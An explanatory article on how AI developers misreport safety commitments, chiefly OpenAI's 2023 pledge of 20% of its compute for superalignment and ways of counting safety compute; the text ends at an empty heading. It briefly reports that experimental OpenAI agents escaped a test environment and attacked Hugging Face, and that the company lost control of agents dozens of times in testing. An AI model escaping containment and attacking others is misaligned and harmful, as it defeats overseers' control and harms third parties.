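# Misreporting of AI developers' safety commitments to donors, staff and regulators

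## What it means to misreport a safety commitment

Companies that build advanced AI models make promises about safety and later tell donors, employees and governments how they are keeping them. The accuracy of those reports is often disputed. In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whether it would honour its promise to put 20% of its computing power into safety research, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. Two months before the senators wrote, about half a dozen people familiar with the team at the centre of the promise had told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to that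 amount.

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's promise covered four years and three of them remained when Kwon replied. Whether his answer was accurate, misleading or just incomplete depends on exactly what the company had promised, which is harder to establish than it seems.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, study and run its models. It is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Compute is scarce inside these companies, so a research team's share largely determines which experiments it can run.

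A safety commitment is a public or contractual statement that a developer will do, fund or refrain from something for the sake of safety. A commitment stated as an amount or share of money, staff or compute is a resource pledge. Many other commitments appear in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out the developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards each level of model capability requires. A system card, which the developer publishes with a model, describes that model's tests, risks and safeguards.

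Misreporting a safety commitment means making a statement about the commitment, or about its fulfilment, that is false or that leads a reasonable reader to a false belief. The definition does not depend on intent, because a donor who gives money based on a wrong figure is equally misled whether somebody invented the figure or copied it from the wrong column. Intent still matters a great deal for blame and for the law.

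### The five parts of a commitment

A commitment that outsiders can test has five parts: what the developer promises, how much of it, out of what total, by when, and who checks. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, makes a promise with all five: "In 2026 we will use 10% of our 100 million chip-hours for research on keeping AI models under human control, and an outside auditor will publish the count." That comes to 10 million chip-hours.

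By the end of the year, the control research had used 6 million chip-hours, up from 2 million in 2025. Larkfield had set aside the full 10 million, but 4 million went unused because the researchers were short of engineers. Another 8 million went into filters that stop Larkfield's chat product from giving harmful answers. Half of the 100 million chip-hours served paying customers. Under the full wording of the promise, Larkfield missed its target. Each row below removes one part of the promise and keeps the year's facts the same.

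| Part left out | What the promise now offers | One honest report | Another honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised | 10% for "safety" | Missed: 6%, counting only control research | Kept: 14%, counting the product filters too |
| How much | "A large share" for control research | Missed: 6% is not large | Kept: three times the 2025 level |
| Out of what total | 10% of "our compute" | Missed: 6% of all 100 million | Kept: 12% of the 50 million left after serving customers |
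| By when | 10%, with no year | Behind: 4 million chip-hours short after a year | On course: the spring budget holds the other 4 million |
| Who checks | 10% in 2026, with no auditor | Missed: the researchers' records show 6 million | Kept: the scheduling system shows 10 million set aside |

Every figure in the table is accurate. The spread grows quickly if two parts are missing. If "safety" and "our compute" are both undefined, a developer could accurately report anything from 6% (6 million out of 100 million) to 28% (14 million out of 50 million) for the same year.

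*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) limited OpenAI's 20% commitment to the compute the company had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. A year later, the senators dropped that limit and asked about 20% of "its computing resources". For a company buying chips fast, the second amount is much larger. The announcement also didn't name anyone to check that OpenAI kept the commitment.

An auditor can't fix a vague promise, but hiring one forces the company to decide what the promise means before the figures come in, when nobody yet knows which interpretation will make the company look best. That is probably the main use of the fifth part.

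Developers can have good reason to word a commitment loosely. Research plans change, and a quota that made sense in one year may be wasteful three years later. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it expected its research priorities to evolve substantially. Vagueness alone is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a promise is flexible or empty.

### Five kinds of gap

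Critics of AI companies tend to use "broken promise" for several different things, and only some of them involve a false report.

A promise may be too vague to test. If Larkfield promises "a large share", nobody can use a later figure to show that it broke the promise. Readers may still form a false belief, because they will assume a number of their own.

A developer can break a clear promise without misreporting it. Larkfield promised 10 million chip-hours and used 6 million. If the company announces that shortfall, it has reported accurately. It misreports the commitment only when somebody at Larkfield describes the promise as kept, or words the description so that readers will think it was.

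A report may already be wrong when the company makes it, as California claims some of OpenAI's were. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly given the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments.

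An accurate report may also become wrong later. Suppose Larkfield truthfully writes on its website in March that control research gets a tenth of its compute. In June it moves that compute to a product launch but doesn't update the page. Anyone who reads the page in September will believe something untrue. Outsiders find this especially hard to detect because they can't see the June decision.

Finally, a developer may reinterpret a promise or withdraw it. Withdrawing it openly, with a date and a reason, is not misleading and is sometimes the right decision. But a company can mislead people by presenting a new meaning as what it always meant. If Larkfield says in December that "safety" always included its product filters, a target it missed at 6% becomes one it beat at 14%. Whether that clarifies the promise or rewrites it depends on the original words and on how the people involved understood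 them at the time, so dated copies of the original matter a great deal in these disputes.

### Lying, recklessness, carelessness and honest error

Suppose Larkfield's head of communications reports that the company did 10 million chip-hours of research. She is lying if she knows the true number is 6 million and wants readers to believe the higher one. She is reckless if an engineer has warned her that the 10 million may include idle hours and she publishes it anyway. She is careless if nobody warned her but a single call to the researchers would have exposed the problem and she never made it. She has made an honest error if she called and compared both sets of records, but a software fault hid the problem from everyone.

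Outsiders see the same false sentence in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, they need evidence of who knew what and when, such as emails, meeting notes and the dashboards people had open. In a large company, this knowledge is often split between teams. The researchers know what ran, the finance staff know the budget, and the communications staff know what the website says, so the company can make a false statement without any one person knowing it is false.

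It can be unclear at the start of a case what a company knew, as California's complaint shows. The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A company can ignore only signs that someone there saw, but it can miss signs that nobody saw, so the allegation leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI saw them. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

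The direction of the errors is a second clue. If each mistake were equally likely to flatter the company or hurt it, ten mistakes in a row would all flatter it about once in a thousand times (1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024). A one-sided pattern therefore makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish carelessness from lying. People recheck numbers that embarrass them and accept ones that please them, so a sincere but careless company will also err in its own favour.

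The speed of correction also matters. Once someone has told the people responsible about an error, they can no longer plead ignorance, and failing to correct even an honest error starts to look like recklessness or worse. The delay should be measured from when staff inside the company find the error, because a company that corrects itself the day after a newspaper story may look prompt but have known for a year.

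### Three legal standards

Courts use three standards to distinguish these states of mind. The hardest to prove is scienter, which means knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that a statement is false or misleading. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, must prove scienter. Larkfield's head of communications would face liability if she had lied or been reckless, but not if she had only been careless.

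Negligence requires less, because the accuser only has to show that the speaker failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Some laws impose liability regardless of the speaker's state of mind. Under these laws, the court looks at the statement and its likely effect on the audience, so even an honest error can count.

California's case against OpenAI rests partly on a law of this last kind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state relies on a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. A business can violate this ban without meaning to deceive anyone, because California courts ask whether the public is likely to be deceived. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards, but it can win on misleading statements without proving that the company knew they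 were misleading. The company's knowledge would still be relevant to the size of any penalty.

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but unreasonable one is still banned. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill.

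The same statement can therefore be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another. A company can defeat a securities fraud claim for lack of scienter even if what it said was false.

### What each audience needs from a report

Donors want to know whether their money did what they gave it for, and the answer decides whether they give again. It can also have legal consequences if they made a restricted gift, which the recipient may lawfully use only for the purpose the donor set. For donors, the important parts of a commitment are what it covers and the total that this is part of.

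Staff use the same reports to choose an employer and to plan years of work. OpenAI put its 20% compute pledge in the opening paragraph of a notice that also invited researchers to apply for jobs. For a researcher considering such a job, the timing of the compute matters at least as much as the total, because chips that arrive in the fourth year can't be used for an experiment in the first.

Lawmakers and regulators have to decide whether voluntary promises are enough, and when to step in. The five senators therefore asked OpenAI how it was evaluating its progress and, if it did not plan to honour the 20%, what percentage it was devoting to safety instead. California's lawmakers gave a related reason for SB 53, finding that developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent enough nor sufficient to protect the public. Regulators need figures they can compare across companies, so a percentage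 that makes sense only under Larkfield's private definitions is of little use to them.

Because audiences need different information, a figure can inform one and mislead another. "10 million chip-hours set aside" is a good statement in a budget meeting, where people are deciding what to set aside. A donor who reads the same figure in an annual letter will probably assume the chip-hours were used for research.

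### Allegations, answers and findings

Most cases in this field are unresolved, so it is necessary to distinguish between what somebody alleges, what the company answers, and what a court or regulator has officially found. By mid-November 2026, California's dispute with OpenAI had produced allegations and a response from the company, but no official finding. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Attorney General's Office set out in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. None of these steps is a finding, and the state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

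In response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His response mostly covers what OpenAI did after July, but the charge of misleading the public concerns what it said before then.

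Some evidence falls between an accusation and an admission. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission normally carries more weight than an accusation, but this one is reported by the party suing OpenAI, and "lost control" may be the state's phrase rather than OpenAI's.

An allegation can also include a factual claim that anyone can check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI had written that it would assign every new model a risk tier in each of four categories. The system cards for its next major models contained no tiers, as any reader can confirm. Whether this omission breaks the law is a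 legal question. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to the assessments it publishes under another of its frameworks.

Silence belongs in none of the three classes. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked about the 20% pledge, which is neither a denial nor an admission. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Their half a dozen matching accounts are fairly good evidence that the team received little compute, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI had committed to provide. The wording of the July 2023 pledge is better evidence of that commitment.

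## How a resource pledge becomes a budget: OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI made its 20% pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new research team called Superalignment. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and signed the announcement as its authors.

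A pledge of computing power has no effect until someone allocates a number of chips to a particular team for a given quarter. Companies usually do this out of public view, but enough people have described OpenAI's process to reporters that outsiders can follow most of it.

### What OpenAI promised

The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. In one sentence of the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Anyone who stopped there would conclude that the compute was for the team. Further down, it wrote that over the following four years it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its main research bet but added that it expected many teams to contribute, including those that would scale up and deploy new methods.

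Leike drew the same distinction in interviews that summer. Asked to explain the announcement in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said the compute would go to "this effort", then rephrased that as the effort of aligning superintelligence. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He explained that his team might invent a method and that another team with more experience of large-scale work might then use most of the compute on it.

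The pledge's purpose was broader than one team but much narrower than safety in general. OpenAI wrote that Superalignment's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. Leike likewise told Wiblin that blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product.

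Leike also explained that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had ordered. The announcement didn't include this definition, which could make the pledged amount much larger if the company had big orders outstanding.

The phrase about four years was misreported almost at once. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute it "has secured over the next four years". This omitted the words "to date", so the pledge seems to cover chips that OpenAI had yet to buy. Leike himself used a shorthand with the same effect when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

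### How far apart the readings are

Let C be the compute OpenAI would use in a year if it ran everything it held in July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's use then triples every year. OpenAI would use C in the first year, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth, for a total of 40C.

On the narrowest reading, OpenAI owed 0.2C in total over the four years. If it owed a fifth of all the compute it used, the total would be 8C, forty times as much. A third reading treats the pledge as a share of the chips themselves. A chip bought in 2023 can still run in 2026, so OpenAI might have meant to set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for all four years. That comes to 0.2C a year, or 0.8C in total.

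One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The table shows what each version would require in the illustration.

| Reading of the pledge | Total over four years | Share of OpenAI's use in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 8C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
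| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, for all four years | 0.8C | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| A fifth of C once, spread evenly | 0.2C | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| A fifth of C once, mostly in the fourth year | 0.2C | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Including chips on order would raise the totals in the lower three rows. If OpenAI had ordered as many chips as it already held, those totals would double, but the narrowest reading of the pledge would still come to only 1% of the compute used over the four years.

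The gap between the readings depends heavily on growth. If use had doubled each year instead of tripling, OpenAI would have used 15C, and a fifth of that would be fifteen times the narrowest reading. With no growth, the top two rows would be identical, because OpenAI would have had only its July 2023 chips. Someone who drafted the pledge without thinking about growth could easily have missed the difference.

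Within weeks, Wiblin raised this with Leike on behalf of his listeners, saying that a fifth of the compute OpenAI had then might look small beside what it would own later. Leike didn't dispute this. He said that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that the pledge was "a lot more" than a threefold increase on that. A team can receive many times what it had before even if its share of the company's compute shrinks every year.

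### Sixteen quarterly budgets

OpenAI allocates its compute through a budget that it reassesses every quarter, according to Kahn's sources. A four-year pledge therefore spanned sixteen quarterly budgets. Spread evenly, 0.2C comes to 0.0125C per quarter. But the announcement gave no quarterly amounts, so a low allocation in any one quarter didn't break the pledge, because OpenAI could make up the difference later.

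Growth in OpenAI's compute also made the pledge easier to postpone. In the illustration, OpenAI uses about 6.75C in each quarter of the fourth year. It could have given alignment research nothing for fifteen quarters and still delivered the full 0.2C with about 3% of its compute in the sixteenth. An executive could choose a product launch over a research request every time and sincerely believe that the pledge had not been broken.

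The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and have it do most of the remaining alignment work by mid-2027. Compute that arrived in the spring of 2027 would have been too late for nearly all of this work.

There was a decent case for starting small, though. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, and that the team would not need very large amounts of computing power until it had automated researchers to run. A budget that began at a few per cent and rose steeply would have suited this plan, so a low figure in the first year is weak evidence of neglect if the researchers had no use for more.

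The Superalignment team had asked for more compute than its quarterly budgets provided. Between budgets, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's request for comment. In the summer of 2023, Leike had told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team would get a lot more compute, even beyond the 20%, if it had a good plan.

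Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests for compute. Chips were scarce, so a high refusal rate may have been normal across the company. The refusals still matter because the team was far below its expected share at the time. It is also hard to argue that the compute went unused for lack of ideas, since the team was asking for more. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious projects.

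### The loss of a sponsor

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part and left the board. He remained formally employed for another six months but never returned to work. According to some reports, he still led the team remotely during that period. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after late November.

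Sutskever's absence affected the team's computing budget because, the sources said, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them agreed with Leike's account of the shortage and said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman.

Another source disagreed about the timing and told Kahn that the team had compute problems from the beginning. If the shortage began in the summer of 2023, neither the boardroom fight nor the loss of Sutskever caused it, and the first budgets after the announcement already fell short of what the team expected. Both accounts could be true if supply was poor from the start and then got worse. Quarterly allocation figures would settle the question, but Kahn's article includes none.

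Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it was redistributing their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and said they would accept later release dates if a model took longer to reach the company's safety bar. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe, which was what the 20% had been for.

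OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team, so the pledge still applied after the team was disbanded. But there was no longer a group whose job was to ask for the compute. The total also became harder to calculate, because anyone who wanted it would now have to separate the relevant chip-hours from the other work in several teams' budgets.

### One or two per cent

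Kahn's article gave no figure for the team's actual share. A New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave one in April 2026. In the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The newsletter Tech Brew summarised the article in the same terms. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

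The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, though in the quoted passage it denies only the claim about better hardware, not the figure of 1% to 2%.

The team existed for about ten months, all in the pledge's first year, so its allocation of 1% to 2% should be compared with the table's first-year column. If the whole pledge was meant for the team, this allocation was far below the 20% that the upper two readings require in that year, and OpenAI breached both. It was also below the 5% needed to spread 0.2C evenly, but that only puts OpenAI behind a schedule it never published. A plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would also have produced a low allocation in the first.

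The schedule matters much more than the total. If OpenAI had promised 8C by July 2027 with no yearly minimum, it could have devoted only 1.5% of its compute to alignment in the first year and still kept the promise by devoting about 20.5%, instead of 20%, over the remaining three years. The first year is a tiny part of the total in a company growing this fast, but it was the year in which the researchers had to show results.

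Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "company's". The four people presumably meant the compute OpenAI had at the time, and the company was adding chips throughout. If it was using twice as much compute by the spring of 2024 as in July 2023, 2% of the new amount equals 4% of the old one, close to the even pace of 5%.

The team's older chips did less calculation per hour than new ones, so if the 1% to 2% figure counts chip-hours, the team's share of OpenAI's actual computing power was even smaller. OpenAI hadn't promised new chips, and any fifth of the compute it held in July 2023 would have aged by the following spring. But a representative fifth would have included some of the best chips OpenAI had that summer as well as the oldest.

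If the compute was not for the team alone, the figure of 1% to 2% becomes a minimum, because other teams may have spent compute on the same problem. To reach even 5%, they would have had to spend 1.5 to 4 times as much compute on aligning superintelligence as the team OpenAI had created for the purpose. Leike had described how this could eventually happen, once another group scaled up his team's methods. It seems unlikely in the first ten months, when by his own account those methods weren't ready to scale.

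### What OpenAI told the senators

In July 2024, five senators asked Altman about the 20% in a letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office. A footnote to that question cites both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article. The senators also asked what steps OpenAI had taken, or would take, to dedicate the compute.

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company had promised to give AI safety, over several years, at least a fifth of the computing resources "we had secured". He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. In this passage he gave no figure for the compute used so far and no schedule for the rest.

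Each retelling of the pledge had changed it in some way, including the shorter version Altman posted publicly on X on 1 August, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduced.

| Version | Share | Of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Over the next four years |
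| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources "we had secured" | AI safety across the company | Over a multi-year period |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

It goes too far to call Kwon's reply, that the compute had never been just for the Superalignment team, an attempt to rewrite history. The fuller sentence in OpenAI's announcement assigned the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and the next sentence mentioned many teams. Leike had told Wiblin the same thing in the summer of 2023, long before there was a shortfall to excuse. The reply still invited suspicion, because OpenAI had used the pledge to launch the team, the announcement's opening paragraph had joined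 the two in one sentence, and the reply came a year later, when the team was gone.

Kwon's use of "AI safety" is much harder to defend. OpenAI had promised the compute for the alignment of superintelligence and had described the safety of ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If product safety counts towards the 20%, the target becomes far easier to reach. The senators had asked about "research on AI safety", so Kwon may have adopted their phrase. But their question doesn't explain his use of "always", which is a claim about what OpenAI meant in 2023 that the announcement contradicts.

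The words "we had secured" are accurate, but few readers would have understood that they fixed the amount as of July 2023, or that on the loosest reading OpenAI could wait until the last year to provide most of the compute. Even Bloomberg's reporters left out the limit, summarising the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" over multiple years, so the wording was probably too obscure for its audience.

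Altman's post included no such limit. He wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to allocating at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI had not said that in July 2023. A reader would reasonably take the post to mean a fifth of all the company's compute, which in the illustration is forty times the narrowest reading of the original pledge. The post also broadened the kinds of work that would count.

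This is probably the clearest case of misreporting in the affair, because the two texts are public and differ, so the case doesn't depend on anonymous sources or on how much compute anyone received. It is not good evidence of an intent to deceive. People shorten things on social media, and Leike had dropped the same words a year earlier, when he had every reason to want the pledge understood. But Altman was answering a controversy about this exact promise, and he could have copied the more careful wording that OpenAI had sent senators the day before.

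### Why the compute did not arrive

The least dramatic explanation is that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for fulfilling the pledge. Sutskever and Leike signed the announcement, but other executives controlled the chips, and one of Kahn's sources said there was never a clear metric for the 20%. Without a number in the budget, the team had to compete for computing power every quarter, and its share depended on how much influence the pledge's sponsor had. This would explain the shortage, the team's confusion about what it was owed, and the decline after Sutskever left. It is less convincing for the period after people complained. Farrow and Marantz report that Leike took the matter to Murati, so from then on at least one senior executive knew there was a dispute, and leaving the metric undefined was a choice.

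OpenAI may have meant the pledge when it made it and later come to value other uses of the chips more, which would fit much of the same evidence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", most of Kahn's sources saw the shortage worsen after November 2023, and Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike described a different approach to safety from the one in the announcement. The main evidence against this explanation is the account of the source who dated the trouble to the team's first months, which would have left little time for priorities to change.

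Some critics believe OpenAI never meant the promise. Thezvi discusses the episode under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". The strongest evidence comes from the New Yorker article, which reports that Murati told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman had also talked about endowing a prize before settling on an in-house team in the spring of 2023. A company can reallocate its own chips every quarter but can't easily take back prize money.

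None of this proves intent. Murati's remark is public only second-hand, and she may have decided in 2024 that the promise was unrealistic without having thought so in 2023. Leike's comment describes what the pledge achieved, which may not be what OpenAI wanted from it. In 2023 he told Wiblin that the pledge showed OpenAI was serious, pointing out that nobody had forced the company to make it. OpenAI also put its chief scientist in charge and built a team of about 25, which suggests the pledge was not a pure fiction.

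The most plausible account combines these. The people who wrote the pledge seem to have meant it, and the people who ran the budget may never have accepted it as a constraint. If so, some executives intended to deliver the compute on the day of the announcement and others did not. Documents could test this. If the first budget after July 2023 had a line for the pledge and later budgets cut it, OpenAI's priorities changed. If no budget ever had such a line, the pledge never reached the people who would have to keep it, and their messages from that summer might show whether that was deliberate.

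The four-year period ends in July 2027. To show that it kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, with and without outstanding orders, and how many chip-hours it had since spent on aligning superintelligence, broken down by year and project. It would also have to separate that research from ordinary safety work on its products. A single percentage for "safety" could satisfy Kwon's version of the pledge even if OpenAI had missed the original.

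## How safety spending is counted

Any percentage a company reports for "safety" depends on which work it counts as safety and which pool of compute it divides by. There is no standard method for deciding either.

### Which work counts

Nearly everyone counts alignment research as safety spending. Most would also count dangerous-capability tests, in which staff check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

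People disagree about whether to count refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, as safety spending. It prevents harm, but it also helps sell the product to businesses, so a developer with no interest in safety would still do some of it. Misuse classifiers, which are AI models that screen customers' requests and the product's answers, raise the same problem. They run whenever customers use the product, so their compute grows with sales.

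Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, from theft. This benefits the public, because criminals could misuse a powerful model, and the company, because competitors could use the model without paying to develop it. Monitoring, as developers now use the word, mostly means having AI systems watch other AI systems for signs of deception or unauthorised access.

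What counts as safety spending depends on the audience. A regulator worried about misuse would want product filters included, while a donor who cares about controlling future models might not.

### One ledger, four shares

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chip-hours in a week, 400 for research and 600 for serving users. Of the research hours, alignment takes 12, dangerous-capability tests take 8 and refusal training takes 40. Misuse classifiers take 60 of the serving hours.

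| Work counted as safety | Chip-hours | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 20 | All 1,000 | 2% |
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 20 | The 400 for research | 5% |
| Both of these, refusal training and misuse classifiers | 120 | All 1,000 | 12% |
| Alignment research, tests and refusal training | 60 | The 400 for research | 15% |

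A company can honestly report any of the four shares if it publishes the definition alongside the number. The 15% share is higher than the 12% share, even though it covers half as much safety work, because a company that leaves out the classifiers can also leave the 600 serving hours out of the total. Dividing all 120 safety hours by 400 to get 30% would be a mistake, because the classifiers' hours are not part of the 400.

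Growth also affects the shares differently. If customer use and classifier compute both double, serving takes 1,200 hours and the total rises to 1,600. The two shares of research compute stay at 5% and 15%, while the shares of total compute fall from 2% to 1.25% and from 12% to 11.25%. A company that published the 5% figure one year and the 12% figure the next could appear to have more than doubled its safety effort without reallocating any compute.

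### Measuring the total

"All our compute" needs a definition as well. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, estimates the compute each large developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which also offer the developers' models to their own customers. Epoch thinks its estimates could change by around 10–25% depending on how it treats those partner-run services.

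Anthropic pays for the compute behind the services and books all of the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the compute and booked only 20% of the revenue. Accountants at the two companies could therefore total "our compute" in the obvious way and include different things. Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips, and Epoch can't cleanly separate DeepMind's frontier work from work for Google's core business.

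Even with a settled definition of safety spending, outsiders' estimates have a wide margin of error. Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If OpenAI published an exact amount of safety compute and an outsider used the central estimate to calculate a share of 5%, the true share could be from 4% to 7% based on that range.

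Chip-hours also differ in how much computing power they represent. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their rated speeds for 8-bit calculations. By that measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 is worth 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 about two-thirds of one. If the ledger's 20 hours of alignment research and tests ran on Trainium2 chips and the other 380 research hours ran on GB200s, safety would still have 5% of the chip-hours but only about 1.3% of the computing power.

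### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic made the most specific disclosure of 2026 on 17 September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with AI's share of the research and people's oversight of AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

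Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week, 13–20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This figure is a share of research compute alone, at one point in time. If research used two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, safety work used about 4% of the total.

When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. How conservative they are depends on how much work was mixed in this way. If another 20 research hours in the ledger had served both aims equally, Anthropic's rule would leave the safety share at 5%, while counting those hours as safety work would double it to 10%.

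Anthropic also acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard industry methodology and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

A single week is a small sample. A large training run could lower the safety share for a few days, and a round of tests before a launch could raise it. More importantly, readers can't judge whether 6% is an improvement without an estimate made by the same rule for an earlier period.

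Journalists disagreed about what a second number in the disclosure, 12%, measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today all describe it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which has nothing to do with safety. The first reading has more support and is arithmetically possible if AI-driven research used no more than about half of all research compute. Otherwise, safety work within AI-driven research would alone have exceeded the 6% estimated for all safety work.

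A third version changed both the numerator and the denominator. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6–12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic used up to 12% of all its compute to monitor its models. This misunderstanding can arise without any deception, because a careful definition takes a sentence to state and news summaries rarely have room for it.

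### OpenAI's shift and its 20% overhead

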